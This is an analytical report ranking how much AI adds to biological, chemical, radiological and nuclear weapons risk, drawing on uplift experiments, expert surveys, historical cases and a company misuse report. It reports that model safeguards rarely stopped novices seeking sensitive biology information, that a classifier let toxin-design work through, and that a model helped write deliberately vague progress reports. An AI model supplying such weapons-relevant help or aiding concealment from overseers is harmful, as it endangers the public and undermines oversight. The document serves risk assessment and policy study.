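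### Novices on paper

AI helps novices much more with answering questions than with doing experiments. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and the other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, or SecureBio, a non-profit that studies pandemic risks.

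Across eight sets of difficult problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also did better than experts, who had used the internet but not AI, on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. This does not mean that a novice with a chatbot can replace a virologist, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, including up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

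The models' safeguards did little to stop the novices, about 90 per cent of whom reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. The novices were limited more by how well they used the models, which often scored higher on their own than the novices did with them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants were not getting the best available help. AI agents that need less direction could let a novice gain more from a model of the same ability.

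### Why the two results differ

Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so better AI cannot explain the difference. Time is a more likely explanation, because AI's advantage in finding information probably shrinks when people have weeks to find it in other ways. Participants in the laboratory trial had up to 156 hours, far longer than anyone had for a written task, and those without AI could use much of that time to look things up. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

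A simple calculation supports this explanation. If lack of knowledge had stopped most of the internet group, and AI had made people four times as likely to have the right knowledge, the laboratory success rate should have risen about fourfold, other things being equal. An increase that large is well outside the trial's interval. Either the internet group eventually found most of what it needed, or written tests don't measure the kind of knowledge that laboratory work requires.

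Tacit knowledge probably explains some of the gap. But AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which takes careful handling, because participants could easily get step-by-step instructions for it. On the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate.

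A novice cannot easily tell a wrong DNA sequence from a right one, but a more accurate model could fix this problem even if the novice's manual skill did not improve. The trial is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 AI but much weaker evidence that novices will gain little from later models. Hong and colleagues call for more tests in physical laboratories as models improve and people get better at using them.

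The participants were poor judges of how much AI helped. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it had helped them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have. Experts who estimate uplift without measuring it could misjudge it too.

### Trained scientists without weapons experience

Most of the public evidence on how much AI helps trained scientists build biological weapons is expert opinion. Specialists at Bajema and Zarka's workshop judged that AI gives the most help to scientists who lack knowledge of weaponisation and to state programmes that want to design new agents. In the main text of their study, however, Bajema and Zarka expect well-resourced states to gain the most. Both assessments rank people with scientific training above novices.

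The reasoning is that AI is most useful to someone who can check its answers and act on them. Bajema and Zarka warn that public models produce plausible but wrong answers, which users need expertise to spot. Many of the experts they interviewed thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers. A trained biologist can recognise many errors, already has practical skill and may have access to a laboratory. The DNA task in the laboratory trial shows what can happen when users lack this knowledge.

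The workshop's other findings make this claim less certain. Participants expected AI to be most useful in early research, such as designing proteins, and to have limited impact on weaponisation. Legitimate science has few uses for weaponisation work, so AI has little data on it to learn from. If scientists mainly lack weaponisation knowledge, that is where AI would help them least. They would still gain from faster research and from help outside their own specialism, but they could fail at weaponisation.

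Survey respondents, by contrast, expected the largest near-term effects in planning, operational support and disinformation, where scientific training probably matters less. They agreed overwhelmingly that generative AI could produce disinformation that complicates the public health response to an attack and increases casualties. A novice could produce such disinformation too, but it would add to the harm only if someone had carried out an attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Jasper Götting of SecureBio, who says researchers understand the operational side of biological weapons less well than the laboratory side. Most tests of AI models cover the laboratory side.

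Neither of the February experiments can show how much trained scientists gain from AI. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed AI's effect on how well participants grew cells, but almost all of the participants were near the bottom of the experience scale. Amazon's researchers excluded skilled people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* argues that including them would exaggerate AI's effect by mixing it with existing ability. A control group of equally skilled people without AI would solve that problem.

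The same paper argues that experts are the wrong people to test, because most safety policies focus on whether a model enables people who previously posed no credible threat. This is a fair description of thresholds for novices, such as Anthropic's CB-1, but not of CB-2 or OpenAI's Critical level, which concern stronger actors.

The group that gains most could also change as models improve. A weak model helps beginners more because it mostly explains things that experts already know, but a stronger one can take on work that experts find difficult. Anthropic says in its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It no longer gives that assurance about its current models. One of the 2025 models, Claude Opus 4, was among those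 available to the novices in the written study, so a model can help beginners with difficult questions before it offers much to specialists.

Specialised biological tools are currently more useful to trained users. A reporter for Transformer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and struggled to understand the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects AI agents to start running such tools for people and explaining the results in plain language. That would reduce trained scientists' advantage in computer work, but not in laboratory work.

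### States and a higher ceiling

A state with an established programme does not need AI to explain basic biology, but AI might let its scientists make a weapon they could not have made with earlier methods. Most terrorist groups would have to rely on public models and commercial tools, but Bajema and Zarka's interviewees thought that custom models and classified data would give technically advanced states the largest gains. Their survey respondents also expected automation to help well-resourced actors in particular scale up production.

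More capable biological weapons would not necessarily kill more people. The workshop participants saw interest in these weapons shifting from mass casualties on the battlefield to assassination, economic disruption and protecting a regime from its opponents. For these purposes, a state might use AI to make a weapon more precise or its use easier to deny. A ranking of risks by expected deaths would largely miss these improvements.

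Many survey respondents doubted that better designs would quickly become better weapons. They described biology as "messy" and considered experiments essential, because living organisms often behave differently from computer predictions. States can afford many more experiments than terrorist groups, so the need for experiments would slow a state but not necessarily stop it.

Public evidence about state programmes is thin mainly because governments keep them secret. Even the people who work in a programme may not know its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An outsider who sees only one project is even less likely to work out its purpose, and if a state runs AI on its own computers, no company sees the work.

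Experiments also cannot easily prove that AI has raised the ceiling of possible harm, because researchers would have to create something dangerous that experts could not make before. Some organisations hold exercises with imagined scenarios instead. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) held one about a fictional pandemic in which attackers had exploited AI and biotechnology. NTI concluded that these technologies are eroding barriers to biological weapons and raising the ceiling of possible harm. Technical and counter-terrorism specialists found the scenario plausible. But the exercise assumed that AI had helped the attackers, so it cannot measure how much help AI gives.

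### Who has misused AI for biology?

AI companies have another source of evidence because they can see some of how people use their products. Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and five of its cases concern biology. The company did not name the countries or institutions. It says that the people involved were working scientists and that it does not claim they intended harm.

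| User | Work | Help from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists connected with a military research institute | A grant application for research that could make a virus more harmful | Safeguards blocked the requests about the application; Claude later helped to edit research documents |
| A researcher at a credible institution outside the United States | Several weeks of planning experiments on how a virus adapts to new hosts | Older, weaker models gave help that Anthropic considers mostly clerical |
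| A customer who sought funding for work at a state-associated laboratory | A grant application for research on how viruses evade the immune system | Claude drafted all of it, including the hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of toxins, and software to optimise them, for a stated medical purpose | Safeguards left most of the work unblocked |
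| A researcher in a national programme | Computer redesign of toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes | Safeguards left most of the work unblocked; Claude also helped to write deliberately vague progress reports |

Four of the five cases had a link to a state institution or programme, and none involved a novice. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they are weak evidence of how common each type of user is, and they do not show that states misuse AI for biology more than novices do. The company also regards openly stated malice as a sign of an unsophisticated user, and expects its safeguards to stop most such requests.

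A wider search by Anthropic gives a better sense of proportion, but it covered only states. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity that it associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both medical and military use.

The cases fit the view that AI speeds up people who are already capable. A virologist with access to a secure laboratory could write a grant application without Claude, so drafting one in an hour with Claude saves time but does not remove the main obstacle to a weapon. Claude's help with hypotheses and experimental design could matter more. The report doesn't compare the scientists' work with what they would have done without AI, so it cannot show how much AI helped them.

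The two toxin projects also show the effect of designing safeguards mainly to stop novices. Anthropic says its biological classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The researchers were experts working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a filter alone cannot separate the two uses, and that companies should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users they have vetted.

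Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, drew a stronger conclusion from the same cases than Anthropic did. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes him calling the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Anthropic describes dual-use research with links to states of concern, and says the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats that Claude has made worse.

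The published details support Anthropic's more cautious wording. They show that scientists hid their locations or were vague about their work, but not that any of them belonged to a weapons programme. Hiding a location is also ambiguous, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, and a scientist there has to evade its restrictions even to do harmless research.

Anthropic found individual hackers running cyberattack campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier, but it reports nothing similar in biology. AI can carry out much of a cyberattack because the work takes place on computers, while a biologist still needs a laboratory. Similarly, in most of the conventional weapons cases Anthropic describes, the users already had hardware and expertise. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, but its field test still appears to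 have failed.

None of the five biological cases involved a known terrorist. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, examines how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major terrorist attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack to use AI, whether cyber, biological or chemical. The paper does not cover nuclear or radiological attacks.

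The Belfer Center's predictions are useful because investigators could check them against a real attack. But they concern how the first attack may occur, so they would not by themselves show how likely an attack is or whether it is more likely to be biological than chemical.

### Should biology rank first?

The argument for ranking biology first is that AI is best at supplying knowledge, and knowledge accounts for more of the difficulty of making a biological weapon than a nuclear one, because a biological weapon needs nothing like fissile material. Some pathogens are also transmissible, so even a small increase in the chance of success could add many expected deaths.

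Bajema and Zarka object that such arguments neglect intent. They think this sensationalizes the biological danger and draws attention away from equally serious effects of AI on nuclear and chemical weapons. History gives them some support. Transformer reports that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

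That record is good evidence that very few trained biologists want to carry out an attack, but much weaker evidence about people who lack the ability today. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned about the latter group, whom he calls "malicious (but otherwise average) people".

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would attempt a biological attack if able. The 150,000 biology PhDs in Righetti's model would probably include nobody like that, so a long period without attacks would be unsurprising. If AI gave the necessary ability to a tenth of his 20 million science graduates, about two of them would be willing to attack, even though nobody's intentions had changed.

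Intent also affects the size of the risk more than it affects the ranking. Few terrorists have tried to build any kind of WMD, and attackers may well prefer explosives, so allowing for intent lowers the estimate for each of the four kinds. The ranking changes only if attackers want some of these weapons more than others.

Two recent publications suggest that AI could matter more for such conventional terrorism. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effects of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks as about as important as CBRN attacks. If they are right, companies may be giving biology too much of their attention, though it could still rank first among the four types of WMD.

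The objection about practical skill is stronger because experiments support it. Most novices in the laboratory trial failed with or without AI, and Amazon's model did not materially help non-experts plan a biological attack. But a trained scientist already has much of the practical skill that novices lack. The case for ranking biology first among non-state threats therefore rests mostly on scientists, whom the public experiments have barely tested. Researchers could safely test whether AI helps scientists by giving postdoctoral biologists an unfamiliar but harmless project and comparing those with and without access to a current model.

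The case for ranking biological weapons as the top risk is weaker for states. A state with its own specialists has less need of the knowledge that makes AI valuable to a graduate working alone. CNAS also expects states to avoid large-scale biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are hard to control. If AI made the weapons more predictable, states might become more willing to use them, as well as more capable of doing so.

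## Where do chemical and radiological weapons fall?

AI probably adds less to chemical risk than to biological risk. A chemical agent does not spread from person to person, so an attacker who wants more victims has to make and disperse more of it, and better advice does little to remove that limit. But chemical plots are common by WMD standards, so even a small rise in their chance of success would apply to many attempts. The historical records behind Amazon's thresholds contain about nine times as many chemical plots as radiological ones.

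Radiological weapons are the simplest of the four types to make and usually the least deadly. They rank above nuclear weapons if the ranking counts attacks by non-state groups, and probably below them if it counts deaths.

### What AI can do for chemical weapons

Bajema and Zarka describe some help from AI at every stage of the chemical weapon pathway, and some difficulty that remains at each.

| Stage | Where AI can help | What remains difficult |
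|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Predicting toxicity, suggesting molecules and ways to make them, finding forgotten research | Confirming in a laboratory that a substance behaves as predicted |
| Acquisition | Identifying materials and suppliers | Obtaining large quantities of controlled precursors |
| Production | Improving the process, automating some laboratory tasks | Handling toxic chemicals safely, producing at scale |
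| Weaponisation | Designing equipment | Achieving a pure, stable agent that disperses well |
| Delivery | Planning, predicting how an agent would spread | Coping with real conditions that differ from the prediction |

Participants in their workshop expected AI to be most valuable for acquisition and for planning how to make an agent, and less valuable for weaponisation. Acquisition is a likely bottleneck for chemical weapons because governments control many precursors, so help at that stage could raise an attacker's chance of success more than an excellent answer about basic chemistry.

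An attacker who has found a supplier still has to obtain the chemical. The seller can ask for a licence or report a suspicious order, and large orders attract more attention than small ones. Survey respondents also thought that false answers and poor data would limit AI's usefulness for illicit purchasing.

Production and dispersal depend even more on physical work. A mistake can poison the person making the agent, and a reaction that works in a small flask may behave differently in a large vessel. The finished agent has to reach people before the air dilutes it too much. Aum Shinrikyo killed people with sarin, but it had money, buildings and trained staff that few terrorist groups can match.

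Robots might eventually do some of this work. Bajema and Zarka's respondents valued AI for controlling and improving chemical processes, but thought it was an exaggeration to say AI could automate most stages. Workshop participants thought automated chemistry lagged behind automated biology, because complex reactions and safety requirements keep people involved.

Automated laboratories may change that judgement. Scientists advising the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that these laboratories are still most common in advanced research, but that commercial equipment is becoming more modular and easier to operate remotely. If they reduce the need for practical skill, they would weaken one of the main barriers that AI currently leaves in place. They could also change the signs that inspectors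 look for, since a small team working remotely may not resemble a traditional weapons programme.

### Who gains most from chemical help?

The workshop participants thought AI would most benefit people with some background in chemistry, who could use it to plan how to make an agent, and actors trying to evade export controls. People with a chemistry background would benefit because, like the trained scientists who probably gain most in biology, they can spot AI's mistakes and act on its good advice.

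Amazon's experiment is consistent with this view, though it tested only non-experts. Their chemical plans showed no material uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* also reports that AI did not improve the science in the plans, but that its help with the non-scientific parts of existing plans came close to the threshold. The model may therefore have helped novices more with organisation than with chemistry.

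*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) describes a suspected plot in India involving someone with more training, a doctor whom police in Gujarat stopped in November 2025 along with two accomplices. He had allegedly turned his flat into a laboratory to make the toxin ricin, under the direction of a handler from an Islamic State affiliate. He used search engines and at least one AI chatbot to research chemicals and possible suppliers, the kind of help that workshop participants considered most valuable. Investigators concluded that he had not yet isolated the toxin.

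The case shows that a suspected terrorist used AI for this purpose, but not that AI gave him anything a search engine could not. It is also only partly evidence about chemical weapons, because toxins fall between chemical and biological weapons. Earlier ricin plots suggest he might have failed to make pure enough material. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, because the perpetrators generally produced crude, very impure material.

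States have less need for basic advice because they can employ chemists. They might use AI to find new agents, but Bajema and Zarka argue that existing methods already work well for many traditional agents, so there is little incentive to innovate. Using an untested molecule also adds a risk of failure. The workshop participants therefore expected AI to improve known classes of agent more than to create fundamentally new ones.

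This argument fits terrorists seeking mass casualties better than intelligence services. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules list particular chemicals for closer monitoring, but the OPCW scientists note that future threats may fall outside them. A government planning an assassination might accept a less reliable agent if investigators were less likely to recognise it. Participants in Bajema and Zarka's workshop saw interest in chemical weapons moving from large-scale military use towards sabotage and targeted killing. For states, AI may therefore add more to the risk of covert attacks than to the risk of mass death.

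### The 2022 drug-discovery experiment

The best-known evidence that AI can design toxic chemicals is older than ChatGPT. Organisers of a Swiss security conference had asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to search for medicines, to speak about how its technology might be misused. The company's model normally avoided molecules it predicted would be toxic, but Fabio Urbina and colleagues reversed this so that it favoured them. Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reported that the model produced 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours.

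The output included known nerve agents that were absent from the model's training data, so the model had learned something about toxicity beyond its examples. This matters because no laboratory could test more than a minute fraction of all possible molecules, whose number a study quoted by Lawfare puts above 10<sup>60</sup>. A program that narrows the search can save chemists a great deal of time in finding either a medicine or a poison.

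But the 40,000 molecules were predictions, which Urbina and colleagues described as "virtual potential toxic molecules". The researchers did not make any of them, so the experiment did not test whether the new ones were as toxic as predicted, or whether anyone could produce them in quantity, keep them stable or disperse them.

The number of molecules a model flags is, by itself, a poor guide to how many are extremely toxic. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in a thousand candidate molecules is extremely toxic, and that a model classifies 95 per cent of both toxic and harmless candidates correctly. Out of a million candidates, it would flag 950 toxic ones and 49,950 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged molecules would be extremely toxic. At that rate, a list of 40,000 would contain about 750 extremely toxic molecules, but the user would need laboratory tests to find them.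 A real model could do much better or worse, depending on its accuracy and on how it chose its candidates.

Reactions to the experiment differed. King's College London, where one of the paper's authors worked, called the paper a "wake-up call" for people who use AI in drug discovery (*Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, 2022). In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and pointed out that enough such agents already exist.

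Both reactions are reasonable because they concern different questions. Companies that had never considered misuse had good reason to start, since reversing the model's purpose took so little effort. But a longer list of possible agents barely increases the danger from a group that cannot make or disperse the known ones. The experiment is more relevant to states with their own laboratories, because they could test candidates and might value an unfamiliar agent.

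Later work has started to fill one of the gaps. The OPCW scientists found that AI now makes it faster to find workable ways to make a molecule and to predict its properties. They warn that misuse of these tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. Bajema and Zarka's respondents strongly agreed that AI can help predict toxicity and design new agents, and many noted that such tools already existed and were improving rapidly. But they thought that turning a design into a weapon would take expert chemists and suitable facilities.

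The same tools can help defenders. The OPCW scientists suggest using AI to anticipate new threats, interpret the complex measurements that identify a chemical, and find inconsistencies in states' declarations. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, from the newsletter osint4cbrne, argues that AI safety tests largely overlook chemical weapons and do not test detection at all. If so, there is little evidence on whether attackers or defenders gain more.

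AI companies' decisions to restrict their models are weak evidence about chemical risk in particular. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* reports that several companies have added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Most of the published tests concern biology, so a company could add these restrictions without having learned much about chemical risk.

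### Why radiological weapons are simple but rarely deadly

Someone making a radiological weapon does not need to enrich uranium, design a warhead, keep an organism alive or synthesise a toxic agent. The design of Amazon's experiment reflected this, as its radiological plans had no weaponisation stage, unlike the chemical and biological ones.

The hardest part of making a radiological weapon is obtaining the radioactive source. Sources are common, but the strongest are heavily shielded and legally controlled, and they can injure anyone who handles them carelessly. AI might help a thief research a site or plan a theft, but it cannot supply the source or protect the thief from radiation.

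Spreading the same amount of material over ten times the area also makes it less dangerous to each person, because each square metre has a tenth as much. A quick death usually requires a high dose, so a weapon that contaminates a large area may kill few of the people in it. The authorities would still have to find out who had been exposed, close the area and clean it. Many people would stay away out of fear even after the danger had passed.

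An accident in Goiânia, Brazil, gives a sense of the scale of radiological harm. In September 1987, scavengers took a radiotherapy source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open without knowing what it was. Relatives and neighbours handled the glowing material for about two weeks before anyone identified it. Four people died. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported that the authorities checked about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated. Workers had to demolish several houses.

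The authorities in Goiânia checked about 28,000 people for every death. An attack could produce a different ratio, because a terrorist would choose where to release the material, while the victims there handled it without knowing what it was. Still, the accident shows that one stolen radioactive source can disrupt a city while killing fewer people than many conventional bombings.

### Is radiological risk lower than nuclear risk?

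Nuclear weapons clearly rank above radiological weapons on severity, since a radiological weapon would more often contaminate an area than kill many people. Sabotaging a nuclear facility could release much more radioactive material than a stolen medical source could, but that involves attacking a facility rather than building a weapon.

Counting economic damage narrows the gap but does not close it. A radiological attack on a business district might kill few people but close offices and shops for a long time, so a ranking based only on deaths would understate the harm.

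Non-state groups are more likely to carry out a radiological attack than a nuclear one, because radioactive sources are much easier to get than fissile material. Osama bin Laden claimed that al-Qaeda had fissile material, but the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point judges that this was almost certainly false and that the group had very likely bought radioactive waste. A scientist gave bin Laden a sketch of a nuclear bomb, but al-Qaeda still lacked the fissile material to build one.

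The same example is a reason not to exaggerate the radiological threat. Having some radioactive material is far from having a source strong enough to cause serious harm. Although radioactive material is widely available, few recorded radiological plots have led to the use of a weapon.

For states, the likelihood ranking probably reverses. A radiological weapon offers a government little that conventional weapons cannot, and it lacks the deterrent value of a nuclear arsenal. Several governments have shown their interest in nuclear weapons by building them at enormous cost.

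The risk AI adds is harder to rank. The earlier worked example for biological and nuclear weapons extends to radiological ones, again with invented numbers. Suppose a non-state group makes one radiological attempt a year, and AI raises its chance of having the necessary knowledge from 0.5 to 0.8. The group has a 0.05 chance of getting a suitable radioactive source and a 0.5 chance of delivering the weapon, and a successful attack kills ten people. The nuclear figures are the same as before.

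| Non-state weapon | Successful attacks a year | Attacks added by AI | Expected deaths a year | Deaths added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiological | 0.0125 → 0.02 | 0.0075 | 0.125 → 0.2 | 0.075 |
| Nuclear | 0.000015 → 0.00003 | 0.000015 | 1.5 → 3 | 1.5 |

In this example, AI adds 500 times as many radiological attacks as nuclear ones, but only a twentieth as many deaths. The added deaths would be equal if each radiological attack killed 200 people instead of ten, or if the chance of obtaining fissile material were one in 200,000 instead of one in 10,000. Nobody can measure that chance well enough to rule out either figure, so it is uncertain which type of weapon would account for more added deaths, even though a nuclear attack is clearly more severe.

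In Amazon's experiment, only the radiological plans showed material uplift, most clearly in the technical quality of plans that people wrote from scratch with AI. This is evidence against the argument that AI adds little to radiological risk because a simple device leaves little to explain. A device that is simple for a physicist may still be unfamiliar to someone with one relevant college course, and a model can more easily fill all the gaps in a short plan than in a long one.

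However, participants did not try to carry out the plans, so they never had to deal with a guard, a locked room or a dangerous source. Specialists instead judged how likely each stage was to succeed, including acquiring materials. If obtaining the source stops most real attackers, a better plan would raise the risk by less than the scores suggest.

The goal is also at least 100 casualties, not 100 deaths, so the specialists' estimate of a 21 per cent chance of mass casualties is not an estimate of the chance of mass death. In Goiânia, 249 people were contaminated and four died, so whether the incident would count as a mass-casualty event depends on how many of those contaminated count as casualties.

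Largely the same technical experts judged the experiment's radiological and nuclear results, so the difference between them is less likely to come from one group of raters being stricter. This makes the results somewhat easier to compare, although the tasks differed greatly.

Amazon's experiment appears to be the only published controlled test of whether AI helps people plan a radiological attack. It involved about 120 people and only one model. Bajema and Zarka's survey left out radiological weapons, so it cannot confirm or contradict the result.

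The label "CBRN" can hide how little evidence there is about individual types of weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that most AI developers' safety frameworks focus on CBRN threats, among other risks, which suggests that they cover all four types. But Zhang found that the policies describe few radiological or nuclear attackers. In April 2026, Hersman and colleagues were still using the results of five expert workshops to set research priorities for AI and CBRN weapons. Only one experiment supports the claim that AI helps novices more with radiological weapons than with the other three types, and it has not yet been repeated with other models and participants.

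## Why do many analysts rank nuclear risk lowest?

The usual argument for ranking nuclear weapons last is that AI mainly supplies knowledge, and that lack of knowledge is rarely what stops people from building a nuclear bomb. The full argument has six premises, though few analysts use all of them:

1. Fissile material is the bottleneck, and software cannot make it.
2. Basic design knowledge was not the main barrier even before AI.
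3. The missing details are classified, so AI training data mostly lacks them.
4. Nuclear weapons work has little in common with commercial work, so progress in civilian AI helps it less than it helps biology.
5. Established nuclear states already have highly refined designs and gain little from better ones.
6. As far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever built a nuclear weapon.

Each of the six premises is at least partly true, but they concern different actors. Someone could accept them all and still think AI makes it noticeably easier for a government to build its first bomb.

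### Who holds this view?

Few publications say outright that AI adds least to nuclear risk. Bajema and Zarka come closest, writing that "AI will transform nuclear weapons less dramatically than biological or chemical weapons". But they add that AI improves capabilities at every stage of nuclear work, and elsewhere they say only that AI "may not" transform nuclear weapons as much. Their ranking also leaves out radiological weapons, so it places nuclear weapons last among only three types.

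The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) also ranks nuclear risk below biological and cyber risk, but only for theft and sabotage. The experts at its workshops set weapons development aside because they could make little progress on it without classified information.

Other organisations only imply the ranking. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities but treats nuclear and radiological ones as a research category. Zhang found that developers' policies describe few nuclear attackers. VCDNP (2025), the Vienna research centre that published Bajema and Zarka's study, notes that the AI community's advice has focused on biological weapons. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, says in *Catastrophic AI misuse* that biological weapons are the new destructive technology that concerns it most. The article has sections on biological weapons, cyberweapons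 and unknown future technologies, but none on nuclear weapons.

If an organisation leaves nuclear weapons out, that is weak evidence that it ranks them low. 80,000 Hours was asking which new weapons AI might create, and nuclear weapons have existed since 1945. OpenAI's research category includes models that could significantly speed up the development of a nuclear threat without anyone noticing. That describes a secret state programme better than a lone novice, so OpenAI has not dismissed the danger. Hersman and Nelson complain in TIME about the focus on lone attackers using viruses, which suggests that some organisations may also leave nuclear weapons out because they have paid less attention to everything else.

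Some specialists avoid ranking the risks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article followed an April 2026 meeting of more than 100 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. It says that AI will affect the two threats differently but that both raise the same governance problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a roundtable that compared uses of AI within the nuclear field. Participants thought weapons research might be one of the less risky uses and were most concerned about AI that advises leaders in a crisis. However, they were discussing states that already have arsenals, not new programmes.

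### Software cannot make fissile material

A country can obtain fissile material by enriching uranium or by reprocessing used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Both require large and costly industries. Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998) shows that the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, spent more than 80 per cent of its money on Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the material. About 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

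These industries are also hard to hide. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* points out that enrichment and reprocessing produce detectable emissions or need large, visible plants, while a state can do the final work on a weapon in small laboratories. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have therefore concentrated on fissile material. Allison and Herzog think the difficulty of getting this material is one reason secret programmes have rarely escaped notice since the Cold War.

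The Frontier Model Forum likewise concludes that "the principal bottleneck for a malicious actor is access to high-quality nuclear material". It therefore suggests that testing and strengthening the protection of nuclear sites may be more useful than focusing on what AI models can do.

For a small group, this premise is close to decisive. However good the advice, a dozen people could not build and run an enrichment plant in secret, so they would have to steal or buy the fissile material.

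The premise is weaker for a state, because software may help the people who make fissile material, even though it cannot make the material itself. Bajema and Zarka's survey respondents thought AI could help to optimise and troubleshoot enrichment, though poor data and the complexity of the process would limit that help. Allison and Herzog go further. They think language models could guide decisions throughout the production of fissile material and, combined with 3D printing, help states make parts that export controls now keep them from obtaining. Both views are expert judgements about what AI might do rather than measurements of its effects.

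Even modest help with producing fissile material could matter to a state. Suppose a programme needs ten years to produce the material and then two years to finish a weapon. AI that cut the time needed for production by a tenth would save one year, as much as AI that halved the time needed to finish the weapon. If the state designed the weapon while producing the material, faster design would save no time.

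### Design knowledge was available before AI

The best evidence for this premise comes from the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, named for the unknown country that might be next to build a bomb. Officials in the United States wanted to know how easily another country could design one without access to secrets. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons design. It asked them to design a nuclear explosive that would give a small country real influence abroad, using only unclassified information.

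W. J. Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), which the government later released with many passages removed, describes the experiment. Three physicists spent about three person-years on it over two and a half years, and two of them, David Dobson and Robert Selden, completed the design. Dan Stober's *No Experience Necessary* (2003) reports that the laboratory eventually told them the design would have worked.

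If two newly qualified physicists could produce a basic nuclear weapon design with the libraries and computers of the 1960s, AI can give people with similar training only limited help with that task. It might save them much of the three person-years the work took, but a government could also save time by hiring more physicists.

The experiment doesn't show that anyone could design a bomb. Dobson and Selden had doctorates in physics, and a person without that training might need AI for things they already understood. They also had help that an outside group would lack, because when they wanted to test part of the design, they described the test on paper and the laboratory sent back the results. They didn't have to obtain any material or build anything, so the experiment didn't test the practical skill those steps require.

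The history of state programmes also suggests that scientific knowledge was not the main barrier. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans calculated that successful programmes begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while those begun later took about 17. Nuclear science had become easier to learn, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the delay. Hymans blames bad management, especially by leaders who interfered with their scientists. Tighter export controls probably contributed too. The 17-year average is rough because only three of the later programmes had succeeded.

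### The missing details are secret

Public sources explain the principles of nuclear weapons, but governments keep the details of real designs secret, so the public text used to train models contains few of them. Bajema and Zarka argue that an AI tool without good data can be useless or dangerously misleading, and most of their nuclear respondents named data as a limit on what AI could do. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers could remove some sensitive public information from their models, although researchers do not yet know how well this works.

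This premise is in tension with the previous one. Dobson and Selden had no classified data either, and they worked out what they needed from published physics. A model that reasons well about physics might be able to do the same, or help someone else do it, even if its training data contained nothing classified.

Secrecy is probably a stronger barrier to an advanced weapon than to a crude one. A small, reliable missile warhead draws on decades of design work and test results, which would be hard to replace by reasoning alone. A terrorist group would not need such a warhead, but a government that wanted to deter a distant enemy probably would.

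Secrecy also does little to limit governments that already have the data, because they can train models on their own records. Bajema and Zarka expect advanced states to do this, but warn that as these governments digitize more of their weapons data, hackers using AI could steal it more easily. A country without secrets of its own might then obtain the data that its AI tools lacked.

### Civilian AI progress helps nuclear work less

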